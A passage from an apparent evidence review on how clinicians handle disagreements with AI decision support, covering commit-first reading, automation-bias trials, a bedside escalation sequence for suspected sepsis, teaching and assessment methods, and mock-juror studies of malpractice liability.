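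| Arrangement | Human judgements per 100 cases | Knee MRI | Heart tracings | Spine X-rays | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 76% | 54% | 79% | 77% |
| Advice shown at once | 100 | 84% | 82% | – | – |
| Commit-first | 200 | 77% | 66% | 88% | 80% |
| Displacement | 126–139 | 87% | 63% | 89% | 85% |
| AI alone | 0 | 80% | 70% | 78% | 82% |

The participants were clinicians, along with some students in the heart-tracing and endoscopy studies. In both direct comparisons, readers did worse when they committed to an answer before seeing the AI's advice than when they saw the advice immediately. In the MRI study, 14 radiologists were right only one percentage point more often with AI than without it, although the AI was right in 80% of cases. They seem to have mostly kept their first answers when they should have changed them.

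These comparisons may make commit-first reading look worse than it is. The radiologists used it on one set of scans and had immediate advice on another, and the heart-tracing study compared two groups of people, so differences in the difficulty of the scans or the skill of the readers may explain part of the gap. Displacement did best in three studies, but Cabitza and colleagues calculated its results by combining answers that people had given separately. It also did badly on heart tracings, where a second reader working alone would be right only about half the time.

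A trial in kidney medicine shows attachment to a first answer more directly. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) had 53 clinicians list their diagnoses for difficult written cases, then showed them GPT-5's suggestion. The clinicians corrected only 85 (48%) of the 178 wrong answers for which GPT-5 had the right diagnosis. Of the 69 answers that were right at first, only one became wrong after wrong advice. Wrong advice probably misleads clinicians more often than this suggests, because the 69 appear to include cases in which GPT-5 was also right.

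Overall, the share of cases in which the clinicians' top three diagnoses included the right one still rose from 25% to 58%, compared with 37% for colleagues without AI. Oddly, their first answers were worse than those colleagues' answers. This may be chance, or people may put less effort into an answer they expect to revise, in which case a compulsory first answer could become a formality.

Commit-first reading also takes time. In *From Tool to Teammate*, doctors who answered first averaged 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 seconds for those who saw the AI's opinion first, a difference that could be due to chance. Leaving out six doctors who did not follow the instructions raises the first figure to 723 seconds and makes the difference statistically significant. An extra minute or so is a small delay in a ten-minute case but a serious one when a patient is struggling to breathe.

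Only Swaroop and colleagues compared the two orders with and without time pressure. In their second experiment, 316 lay volunteers chose medicines for imaginary aliens by following written rules. The AI gave a poor or wrong suggestion in about 40% of puzzles.

| | Score | Time per puzzle | Poor or wrong suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No timers, advice at once | 77% | 76 seconds | 41% |
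| No timers, commit-first | 79% | 79 seconds | 36% |
| Timers, advice at once | 74% | 41 seconds | 59% |
| Timers, commit-first | 76% | 55 seconds | 44% |

Under time pressure, people who committed to an answer before seeing the advice were less likely to accept bad suggestions, but they took about a third longer and did not score significantly better. The benefit may depend on the person and the task. Among volunteers who saw a mixture of formats, those inclined to accept bad advice scored 70% on hard puzzles when they committed first and 55% when they saw the advice immediately. The others scored equally well either way and were faster with immediate advice.

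Swaroop and colleagues cite experiments by Cao and others in which people usually followed the AI less when they had less time to revise their first answer after seeing its advice. A department that requires clinicians to answer before seeing the advice, but gives them no time to reconsider, may therefore leave their mistakes uncorrected.

With advice on request, the clinician opens the AI's answer only if she wants it. This adds no time in easy cases, and she does not have to give her own answer before seeing the AI's. But she has to realise that she needs help, so it does little for someone who is confidently wrong. The Finnish teams used this arrangement and their results were not encouraging, but their pilot did not compare it with any other way of showing advice. Swaroop and colleagues leave open its effect under time pressure.

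Commit-first reading seems best suited to planned work, particularly difficult cases, when time is set aside for a second look. In an emergency, a clinician can still take five seconds to say what she thinks is wrong before she looks at the score.

### A sequence to rehearse

When a disagreement arises at the bedside, a short, fixed sequence of steps saves the clinician from having to invent a method under stress. The sequence proposed below combines findings from these experiments with ordinary clinical practice and team training, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

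1. Name the conflict.
2. Check the inputs.
3. Ask which error would be worse.
4. Take a reversible step or do one quick test.
5. Call a colleague.
6. Set a time to reassess.

Suppose a 68-year-old man is recovering from bowel surgery. At 2 a.m., his nurse finds him confused, with blotchy legs. He is breathing 26 times a minute, up from 18 at 10 p.m., and his systolic blood pressure (the upper figure) has fallen from 150 to 104. The hospital's sepsis system rates him as low risk. If he were unresponsive or barely breathing, she would skip the sequence and make the emergency call at once, but he is neither, so she has a few minutes.

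She first says to the nurse beside her, "His score is low, but I think he's getting worse." Saying this aloud lets the nurse respond to her concern and commits her to a view before she starts looking for reasons to believe the score. The evidence for this step is indirect and comes from the mixed results on commit-first reading.

She then checks what the score is based on. The last breathing rate in the record is four hours old and the last blood test is from the previous morning. His pulse looks normal because he takes a beta blocker, which slows the heart. The system has no information about his confusion or his skin. She enters the new measurements. If the score rises, the disagreement is settled, but if it stays low, she still has two findings that it doesn't include. The doctors in the simulated ward did not go back to the data unprompted, so this step probably needs practice, though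 no experiment has shown that practising it improves decisions.

The third step is quick here. Missing sepsis could kill him, while an unnecessary blood test and a doctor's visit would take half an hour. A phone call is therefore justified at a risk far below the treatment threshold worked out earlier. The earlier sepsis calculation also showed that a low score gives little reassurance to someone already worried. This step is based on arithmetic and has not been tested in disagreements with AI.

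She can arrange a lactate measurement, which many hospitals can do within minutes. A high result would support her, but a normal one would not rule out sepsis. If the team is considering fluid, it can first raise the patient's legs and measure whether his heart pumps out more blood. Raising the legs moves blood towards the heart, as a dose of fluid would, but the team can reverse the effect by lowering them. Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, recommend this kind of check because a large fixed volume of fluid can harm some patients. They cite a trial, ANDROMEDA-SHOCK-2, in which doctors gave extra fluid only to patients likely to respond to it, as part of a personalised approach. Patients treated this way received less fluid and needed organ support for a shorter time. The trial is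 good evidence about treating septic shock, but it did not test how to settle a disagreement with software.

The most relevant evidence from clinicians is on calling a colleague. In the simulated ward, doctors wanted a second opinion in 40% of cases before they saw any advice, and in 57% after they saw an unsafe recommendation. Junior doctors asked more often than senior ones (70% against 28%). The experiment recorded only the request, so it can't show whether the second doctor would have chosen better.

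Some hospitals have built the call into the system. Nguyen and colleagues describe Sepsis Watch, in which a rapid response nurse reviews the model's warnings and follows a set procedure for getting help. Hospitals using this approach gave antibiotics sooner. But the procedure starts with a high score, and this patient's score is low. He needs a procedure that a nurse can start based on her concern alone. When she calls, she should describe the breathing, blood pressure and confusion before mentioning the score, so the doctor can form a view without it. This applies the logic of commit-first reading to a conversation, and it too is untested.

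Before hanging up, they agree on a time and a trigger: "If he's still breathing faster than 24 at half past two, we call intensive care, whatever the score." Reassessment is standard in sepsis care, and fixing the trigger in advance makes it harder for either of them to explain away the next set of measurements.

### When a colleague sides with the system

The doctor may reply that the score is low and that the nurse should keep watching. Team training offers two techniques for this, both developed for disagreements between people. In graded assertiveness, the speaker uses firmer words at each step. A common version goes from "I'm concerned" to "I'm uncomfortable" to "This is a safety issue." Everyone on the team learns the phrases, so the doctor knows to stop and listen on hearing the third.

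Under the two-challenge rule, which comes from aviation, a team member who sees a danger states it, and states it again if she gets no adequate response. If the second attempt also fails, she goes to someone more senior or takes other action to protect the patient. Here the nurse might say, "I'm concerned that he's septic. He's confused and his pressure has dropped by a third." If the doctor again cites the score, the nurse repeats her concern with the evidence the score leaves out. If that fails too, she calls the rapid response team herself.

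None of the experiments in this section tested either technique, but the simulated ward included something close to a challenge. After doctors had decided whether to stop an unsafe recommendation, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change their minds. Only two of the 38 doctors were persuaded to accept the unsafe advice, and both were junior. Resisting was the right choice because the nurse was wrong. Festor and colleagues did not test a case in which the nurse was right and the doctor trusted the AI too much. If doctors are equally hard to persuade then, repeating the concern will often fail. The last step of the two-challenge rule may therefore be the most useful, because it lets the nurse get help without first persuading the doctor.

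## How is handling disagreement taught, and does the teaching work?

A ward team could rehearse the nurse's sequence together, but most teaching about AI is more general. It consists of a lecture on how the models work, some practice in writing prompts, and perhaps a workshop on checking the output. Many clinicians have not had even that. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 136 imaging professionals in 25 countries, of whom only 10.3% had received formal training in AI.

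People who run courses rarely find out whether the teaching works. Li and colleagues describe a three-day programme after which radiology residents felt more confident about their knowledge of AI, and 75% said the content applied to their work. Most evaluations in the review measured confidence or satisfaction, and few used objective tests. Residents can enjoy a course and feel better prepared but still accept wrong answers from AI.

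### Trained physicians and wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, *NEJM AI*, 2026) tested how trained physicians respond to wrong answers from a language model. All 44 participants, from several medical institutions in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendation for each case, and could also use conventional reference sources.

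Half the physicians saw the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six. The trial's registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant, and says trained doctors should be able to identify them.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
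|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The differences in the last column are larger than simple subtraction gives because the researchers adjusted them statistically. They are averages over all six cases. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. The errors could have misled only those participants, so the effect on them was probably even larger.

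These figures don't show whether the course worked, because everyone had taken it. If untrained physicians would have lost 25 points, the course prevented almost half the harm. If they would have lost 14, it made no difference, and if they would have lost only 8, it made things worse, perhaps by making people more comfortable with the model. The trial does show that after 20 hours of training, physicians remained vulnerable to errors they should have been able to catch. Part of the 14-point loss may also come from missing the benefit of correct advice, as in Dratsch's mammography experiment, because the comparison group received correct advice rather than none. An earlier trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, can't measure the effect of training either, since all 60 of its participants were trained.

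Zwaan and colleagues raise a different objection, that wrong advice from a human colleague misleads doctors in the same way. *Do as AI say*, described earlier, supports them. Physicians with less expertise in the task were especially likely to agree with advice, whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a person. If the problem is how people treat advice in general, a course on how language models work may help less than practice in checking any proposed diagnosis against the patient. But wrong advice from an AI is no less harmful because colleagues also give it, and doctors can consult a language model far more often than they could interrupt a colleague.

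No published trial seems to have randomly assigned clinicians to take a course on handling AI advice or no course, then given both groups the same mix of right and wrong advice. The trust exercise described earlier did not make physicians' diagnoses more accurate, which hints that such courses may not help. Randomised trials of training are possible. In one that Li and colleagues review, 12 radiology residents learned to grade breast ultrasound images. Those who studied alone averaged 38 points out of 100, those who studied with diagnostic software averaged 52, and those who studied with an expert averaged 54. But that trial used AI to teach radiology and did not test what the residents would do when the software was wrong.

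### Changing the display

In a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) kept the same training but changed what physicians saw on screen. They randomly assigned 72 AI-trained physicians to diagnose six cases with or without two additions to ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. Both groups saw planted errors in three of the cases.

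The first addition was a statement of how accurate ChatGPT is on standard medical test sets. The second was a numerical rating and a coloured light for each recommendation. According to the trial's registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three language models each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average determined the colour. An average below ChatGPT's usual accuracy gave a red light, and one above it but short of 100% gave orange. Green required 100% from all three.

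Physicians who saw the additions scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). They saw both additions, so the trial can't show which one helped. The overall score also combines two possible benefits. A red light could make a physician reject wrong advice, and a green or orange one could encourage her to accept correct advice she would otherwise have dismissed.

The light may be less reliable for real errors than for the planted ones. The researchers altered ChatGPT's recommendations and then asked three unaltered models, including GPT-5.1 itself, to rate them. A model has a good chance of noticing an error that someone else inserted. But it may rate its own mistakes highly, and other models trained on similar text may agree, so the physician could see a reassuring colour beside a wrong diagnosis.

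The evidence for changing the display is stronger than the evidence for the course, but only because Qazi and colleagues compared the display with an alternative, which nobody has done for the course. The two trials therefore don't show that changing the display works better than training physicians. The additions to the display may even depend on the course, since physicians who had never learned to evaluate a model's output might not know what to do about a red light.

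Displays and training also fail in different ways. A coloured light appears with every recommendation, even when the physician reading it is tired. But it doesn't help with software that lacks it, and physicians could come to trust the colour without reading the recommendation, which would be another form of automation bias. Physicians take a trained habit with them from one system to the next, but the habit may not last.

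A trial could separate the effects of the course and the light by giving one group the course, one the light, one both, and one neither. It would have to be large, because with 72 physicians the interval around the light's effect was more than 12 points wide. Halving that width would take about four times as many people, or nearly 300.

### Practising on a system's weak spots

General warnings that AI can be wrong give a clinician no idea when to be careful. In older research, people experienced failures during training instead. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey published a laboratory experiment in which 24 people ran a simulated process-control system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid occasionally fail during training later checked its recommendations more thoroughly than those who had not, though still not always enough. More checking also does not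 guarantee fewer mistakes, since someone can look at the right information and misread it.

In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023), Mozannar and colleagues taught people where a particular model tends to fail. Their software searches for groups of similar cases in which users would rely on the AI too much or too little. A language model describes each group in plain words, and users then practise on examples from that group. For the biased model in Jabbour's trial, a description might be "overestimates pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over".

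The researchers tested the method on two nonmedical tasks. On driving images, people alone and the AI alone were both right about 79% of the time, but people using the AI without practice were right only 77.2% of the time. Practice on the weak spots raised accuracy. A simpler form of practice did not raise it significantly, which suggests the benefit came from learning about the weak spots and not just from getting used to the task.

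On exam questions, people using the AI scored about 75% whether or not they had practised. That was slightly above the AI's own score, which was about 20 points higher than that of people working alone. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the AI's large lead, and the explanations it already provided, left little for practice to improve. In terms of the four-zone framework, this kind of training should help most where clinician and AI are about equally accurate but make different mistakes.

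In medicine, somebody first has to find the model's weak spots, using enough local cases with known outcomes, and a software update can change where those weak spots are. *From Accuracy to Readiness* (Lee, 2026) proposes a way to keep such training current. Users first practise on a collection of the model's failures and on pairs of cases in which a small change in the input reverses the output. They then get a short card that lists when to trust the system, when to double-check and when not to use it. As new failures emerge, the team adds them to the practice cases and revises the card. For the sepsis score in the last section, the card might include an instruction to check how old the last breathing rate is and a reminder that the score doesn't account for confusion or blotchy skin. The paper builds on earlier work on introducing AI to health professionals. It proposes a way to measure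 results but does not report a trial.

*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared clinicians with and without "completed training", meaning medical training. The 21 clinicians each read four children's records and decided whether to refer the child for an autism evaluation. For two of the four, software underlined behaviours relevant to autism and suggested a diagnosis. None of the clinicians had any formal education in AI, so the study does not show whether AI training changes reliance.

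| Correct decisions | Software right | Software wrong | No software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still in medical training | 11 of 16 | 0 of 4 | 13 of 20 |
| Completed medical training | 9 of 16 | 4 of 6 | 15 of 22 |

The trainees followed the software both when it was right and when it was wrong. The fully trained clinicians resisted wrong suggestions better but did slightly worse than the trainees when the suggestions were right. Leroy and colleagues interpret this as scepticism that can become excessive. The pattern was statistically significant, but the 0% figure for trainees comes from only four decisions.

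In one of the two cases the software got wrong, the researchers had accidentally left a sentence in the record stating that the child had autism. The software suggested that the child did not have autism, and four of the six clinicians who saw that suggestion got the case wrong, compared with three of the six who worked without it. Leroy and colleagues reasonably recommend training in AI for anyone who uses such software, but their study did not test whether such training helps.

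### Talking a disagreement through

Much clinical teaching takes place in short conversations between a supervisor and a trainee about a patient they have just seen. Abdulnour and colleagues cite a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed a language model's wrong answers to clinical scenarios. A supervisor therefore can't assume that a trainee who used AI has checked what it wrote. Two published guides suggest what supervisors can ask trainees.

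In *When Clinical AI and Learner Reasoning Conflict*, Heslin (2026) calls her approach SEED, for surface, explore, evaluate and decide. In one of her invented cases, a medical student in an emergency department examines a 52-year-old woman with sharp chest pain. The pain changes with her position, and pressing on her chest reproduces it. Her heart tracing is normal and she has no worrying risk factors, so the student wants to send her home with a cardiology appointment. The AI tool in the patient record processes the complaint "chest pain", rates her risk as intermediate and recommends admission for repeated troponin tests, which detect damage to the heart muscle.

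A busy supervisor could end the matter by saying "Just admit her" or "Ignore that thing, it always says that." The student would learn to defer in the first case and to dismiss in the second. With SEED, the conversation takes a few minutes longer:

- **Surface.** The supervisor asks the student to explain his reasoning and say exactly where the AI's recommendation differs from his.
- **Explore.** She asks what he weighed most heavily and what information the tool uses. He relied on the kind of pain and the examination, while the tool may have had little more than two words to go on.
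- **Evaluate.** She asks how confident he is, what would change his mind, and what would happen if each plan turned out to be wrong. His mistake could send a woman home with a heart attack, whereas the tool's could cost her an unnecessary night in hospital. He might now suggest troponin tests before she leaves, which is neither his first plan nor the tool's.
- **Decide.** She asks how he would record and justify a disagreement with the tool, how he would explain the plan to the patient, and what follow-up the remaining uncertainty calls for.

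Abdulnour and colleagues' guide, DEFT-AI, adapts an existing teaching method whose steps are diagnosis, evidence, feedback and teaching. *Educational Strategies for Supervision of AI Use* summarises how each step works. Suppose the tool's recommendation unsettled the student, so he asked a language model, whose answer was also that the woman should stay.

In the diagnosis step, the supervisor asks him to reason aloud, then asks which AI he used, what he typed, and whether its answer supplemented his own thinking or replaced it. He typed "52-year-old woman with chest pain, should she be admitted?" The model therefore had no more information than the first tool, so its agreement adds almost no evidence.

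In the evidence step, she asks what supports and what contradicts a heart problem, and how he checked the AI's answer. She may also have him present the case without AI to see whether he can reason through it on his own. *Teaching Medicine in the Age of AI*, a set of teaching slides from the US hospital system Ochsner, adds two useful questions for the feedback step: where did the learner's reasoning diverge from the AI's, and which of them was right? In this case, the supervisor would have to return to the second question when the test results come back.

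In the teaching step, she might cover how much a tender chest wall lowers suspicion of a heart attack, and what a complete prompt would have included. She also advises him on how to work with AI. Abdulnour and colleagues distinguish "centaurs", who divide tasks between themselves and the AI and keep the critical decisions, from "cyborgs", who work back and forth with it throughout. They recommend the centaur style for risky or uncertain tasks, such as this one, and the cyborg style for well-defined tasks where little can go wrong.

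In practice, the guides differ mainly in when a supervisor uses them. SEED is for cases where the learner and the AI disagree. DEFT-AI applies whenever a learner has used AI, including when both give the same wrong answer and nothing alerts the learner to the error. SEED covers the patient's care more fully, because it ends with a decision, an explanation and a follow-up plan.

Both guides could lead a learner to distrust the AI if the supervisor asks only what it missed. She should also ask what the AI might have detected that the learner did not. Heslin suggests asking the AI why its output differs from the learner's assessment, and *Teaching Fellows About AI* (2026), AAAAI's handout for supervisors of allergy trainees, recommends asking AI to explain its reasoning. But the experiments on written rationales show that a fluent explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive. Asking which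 facts the system used is safer, because the learner can compare them with the chart.

Nobody appears to have tested whether either guide improves trainees' decisions. Heslin presents SEED as a proposal that still needs evaluation.

### Simulation with planted errors

Nguyen and colleagues recommend simulations in which some of the AI's advice is deliberately wrong, along with "diagnostic time-outs", which are pauses to think when the advice conflicts with what the clinician finds at the bedside. Researchers have used planted errors mainly to measure how clinicians behave. A teacher would add feedback after the learner has given a first answer, seen the advice and given a final answer. The teacher would explain whether the advice was right and what in the case could have shown it. Without this feedback, learners might learn the planted error as correct practice.

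The AI errors used in training need to be subtle enough to miss but still possible to find, as in Qazi's first trial. Doctors who trained on extreme doses, like those in Festor's simulated ward, would mostly learn that they can recognise such doses.

Deciding how many errors to include is harder. If a hospital's AI is wrong in 5% of cases, a realistic session of 20 cases would contain one error on average, and about 36% of learners would see none (0.95^20). Teachers therefore have to include more errors than is realistic, and learners may conclude that the AI on their ward is wrong just as often. Teachers might prevent this by stating the real error rate at the start and end of the session, or by including correct advice that looks surprising, which would also let learners practise changing their minds.

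Medical schools have begun to try exercises on automation bias. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then used a purpose-built web application with a chatbot. There is still no evidence that planted-error sessions make clinicians safer with real patients. The closest support for them is Bahner's experiment, which involved neither clinicians nor patients.

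### Reviewing real disagreements

Disagreements also arise in ordinary work, and these have the advantage of involving the hospital's own patients and software. Hodder, a medical student writing for the American College of Radiology, proposes teaching rounds in which residents look at scans that the department's AI has flagged for bleeding around the brain, say whether they agree, and explain why. Departments could also keep a library of the AI's misreadings, such as a chest X-ray on which the AI marks a dense area as an infection but a radiologist who knows about the patient's operation recognises scar tissue. Hodder expects such sessions to expose trainees to a wide range of cases faster, but reports no test of them.

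A library of only the AI's mistakes would teach the wrong lesson, for the same reason as a simulation full of errors. Review meetings should also include cases in which the clinician wrongly rejected the AI's advice. For instance, a screening service like PRAIM's could bring back any case in which a radiologist rejected a safety-net suggestion about what later proved to be cancer. Withholding the outcome until everyone at the meeting has committed to an answer would help, because errors look obvious in hindsight.

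To find these cases, a department needs to log the clinician's first view, the AI's advice, the final decision, the reason for any disagreement and the outcome. Reviewers could then sort good overrides from bad ones. They would also need a sample of cases in which the clinician accepted the advice, to find errors that nobody questioned.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) is a field study of AI Consult, software that reviewed clinicians' work during visits and showed red when it detected a likely serious problem. The researchers used a simple log to count the visits in which the first assessment was red ("started red") and those in which the last one was ("left in red"). Clinicians who could see the warnings came to avoid common mistakes before any warning appeared, so the feedback seems to have trained them. They may partly have learned to write notes that didn't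 trigger red warnings, which would lower the counts without helping patients.

The log also showed which clinicians most often left visits in red. They did so more often towards the end of the study, and the researchers suspect that they had generally stopped engaging with the software. A supervisor could talk to them, but shouldn't assume that every ignored warning was a mistake. When two human raters judged the same visits for errors, their agreement was low, between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

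### Assessing both kinds of mistake

To assess how a learner handles AI advice, an examiner needs the learner's first answer, the AI's advice and the learner's final answer for each case. Four combinations of these are informative.

| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | What the learner did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | Resisted wrong advice |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Let wrong advice mislead her |
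| Wrong | Right | Right | Accepted a correction |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Rejected good advice |

Suppose a learner works through 40 cases, half with right advice from the AI and half with wrong advice. When the advice is wrong, her first answer is right in 13 cases, and she keeps it in 12 of them. When the advice is right, her first answer is wrong in 8 cases, and she accepts the correction in only 3. She never abandons a right answer when the AI agrees with it. Her total rises modestly, from 25 correct answers to 27. Her teacher can learn more from the separate scores, which show that she resisted wrong advice 92% of the time but accepted good corrections only 38% of the time. She needs practice in changing her mind, and another lecture on automation bias could make her worse at it.

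Lee suggests comparing the learner's final answers with those of an ideal decision-maker, who always picks the better of the learner's first answer and the AI's. Here the ideal decision-maker would get 33 answers right, six more than the learner did. She missed five of the six by rejecting the AI's correct answer and one by abandoning her own correct answer for the AI's wrong one.

An overall score can also hide the opposite problem. In Rainey and colleagues' radiography experiment, students' accuracy rose by 4.4 points overall after they saw the AI's feedback, even though it fell when the AI was wrong.

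*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of middle-ear infections, reports one index for the AI leading people to a wrong diagnosis and another for people keeping their own wrong diagnosis when the AI was right. A value above 1 on either index means that the failure it measures tended to happen.

| Experience | Misled by wrong advice | Rejected right advice |
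|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Up to 5 years | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 6–10 years | 1.1 | 0.75 |
| 11 years or more | 0.9 | 0.68 |

The most experienced doctors were best at both using correct advice and resisting wrong advice. But in the autism study, the fully trained clinicians were better only at resisting wrong advice. Seniority is therefore a poor guide to how well a clinician handles AI advice, so this should be tested directly.

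Small tests are unreliable for judging individuals. The learner above accepted three of eight corrections, so the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 76%. Six cases, as in Qazi's trials, are enough to compare groups but far too few to certify one physician. Questionnaires about trust are not a reliable substitute, because Lee cites several studies in which people's stated trust in AI corresponded only weakly to how they used it.

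Heslin also proposes watching learners at work with an observation form, having them defend their decisions in case discussions, and asking them to write about real disagreements in their portfolios. These methods can show reasoning that a score does not, such as whether a student went back to the patient before overriding an alert. They have not been tested as measures of reliance, and a student could write an excellent account of a poor decision.

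Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that reliance should not be the main target, because measures of trust, acceptance and accuracy on the AI's own task miss some of the ways clinicians use AI successfully and some of the ways it fails to help. For example, a nurse might reject a sepsis alert but go to see the patient because of it, and discover that he is bleeding. A log would record an override of a false alert, although the alert may have saved him. Reliance scores are still useful in exercises where the teacher knows the right answer, but in real care an assessor also has to ask what the clinician did next.

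Lee would also measure whether the skill lasts and whether it transfers to new cases and new versions of a model. A test at the end of a course can't measure either. A hospital could retest staff after six months and after each major software update. After an update, someone who had memorised the old version's weak spots might do worse than a colleague who never learned them.

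## Who is responsible for an override, and what training do the rules require?

A clinician who has learned to judge AI advice well may still hesitate to act on her judgement, because others can blame her for either decision. A patient's lawyer can ask why she followed bad advice instead of thinking for herself, or why she ignored a correct warning on her screen. Radiologists disagree about who would be legally responsible when AI contributes to a bad outcome. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to carry the responsibility, and another 41% wanted the radiologist and the manufacturer to share it.

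In both the United States and Germany, a patient who sues for malpractice generally has to prove that the clinician owed her a duty of care, breached it and so caused her injury. The dispute is often about the breach, which depends on what a reasonably careful practitioner would have done in the same circumstances. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) explains that in the US, lay juries usually decide this after hearing experts for each side, while German judges rely heavily on an independent, court-appointed expert. There are too few real cases involving medical AI to show how courts will treat an override, so researchers have asked people to judge hypothetical ones.

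### How mock jurors judge a disagreement

Legal scholars had worried that doctors would avoid unusual AI advice because courts favour standard care. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this on about 2,000 US adults in March 2020. In their scenario, an AI system recommends either the standard chemotherapy dose or five times that dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. Her doctor accepts the recommendation or gives the other dose, and the treatment always harms her. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024, adding German adults and 248 German physicians, who stood in for court-appointed experts.

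| AI recommended | Doctor | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose | Rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose | Accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose | Rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The paper prints the 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint.)

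All four groups gave their lowest rating to the doctor who rejected a standard recommendation. He had departed from both the AI's advice and normal practice, but the other rows let us roughly separate the two effects. In the 2020 sample, ratings were 1.22 points higher when the doctor gave the same dose with the AI's support instead of against its advice, and 0.68 points higher when he gave the standard dose instead of the unusual one. By 2023, these differences had shrunk to 0.42 and 0.29 among US adults. People may have become less impressed by AI, but the two surveys also recruited participants differently.

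A doctor who rejected an unusual recommendation and kept to standard care gained no clear protection. In 2020, participants rated him slightly lower than a doctor who accepted it, and participants in the later samples rated the two about equally. The evidence comes from a single scenario about a drug dose, and participants heard no expert witnesses and did not discuss the case with other jurors.

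Radiologists face a different problem, because an AI mark is evidence that there was something to find. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Bernstein, Baird and colleagues in which more than 1,300 people judged a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. In one version, the radiologist missed a stroke patient's brain bleed. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the case did not mention AI, half when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it.

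Participants were more lenient toward the radiologist when they knew how often the AI made mistakes. Among those who read that both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, a third sided with the patient if they were also told the AI's false omission rate (the share of scans it calls normal that are in fact abnormal), compared with half of those who were not told. Bernstein suggests that people tend to assume AI is always right, and that they sympathize more with a radiologist who contradicts it once they know it makes errors. The local error figures that clinicians need to interpret alerts might therefore also help them defend a decision later.

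These results give a radiologist a reason to accept a mark she believes is wrong. If she dismisses it and the patient turns out to have a bleed, the mark becomes evidence against her. Accepting it when the patient is healthy usually leads to an unnecessary test, which is less likely to end in a lawsuit. Baird makes this point in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, adding that patients face anxiety and further tests, and everyone else pays through higher healthcare spending.

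The same release reports a follow-up experiment, published in March 2026, on whether the order of reading affects blame. All 282 participants read that an AI had correctly flagged a brain scan and the radiologist had still called it normal. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the study's preprint, reports that 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. When she had read it first without AI and then again with it, 74 of 140 (52.9%) sided with the patient. That is close to the 56% in the earlier experiment's version without AI, so reading first without AI may remove most of the extra blame.

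This is a legal argument for commit-first reading, which had mixed effects on accuracy in the experiments described earlier. The radiologist in the second version formed her own view first and also looked twice, so the experiment can't show which of these influenced the participants. The trade publication AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a double reading would reduce blame when the AI misses the abnormality.

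### How a permanent record affects decisions

Members of the same Brown group had earlier tested whether a lasting record of the AI's result changes what radiologists decide. Radiologists read 90 chest X-rays and said whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. They read the set once without AI and then three more times, at least a month apart, with results they believed came from AI. The researchers made 12 of these results wrong, including eight in which a healthy patient's X-ray was labeled abnormal.

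On those eight, the radiologists requested an unnecessary scan 51.4% of the time without AI. The rate was 80.5% when they believed the hospital would delete the AI's result from the patient's file, and 86.0% when they believed it would keep the result. The difference between deleting and keeping was statistically significant but small, about two decisions in 40, since the analysis covered only five radiologists. The wrong advice raised the rate far more than keeping the result did. On the four cancers that the AI called normal, radiologists also missed more when they thought the hospital would keep the result (33.0% against 26.7%), but chance could explain this. Nobody in the experiment could be sued, so fear of a lawsuit might have a larger effect in practice.

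Deleting AI results would be a poor remedy even if the effect were larger. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some hospitals permanently keep AI findings on the stored images. A department that deleted them would lose the record of disagreements it needs for teaching and review.

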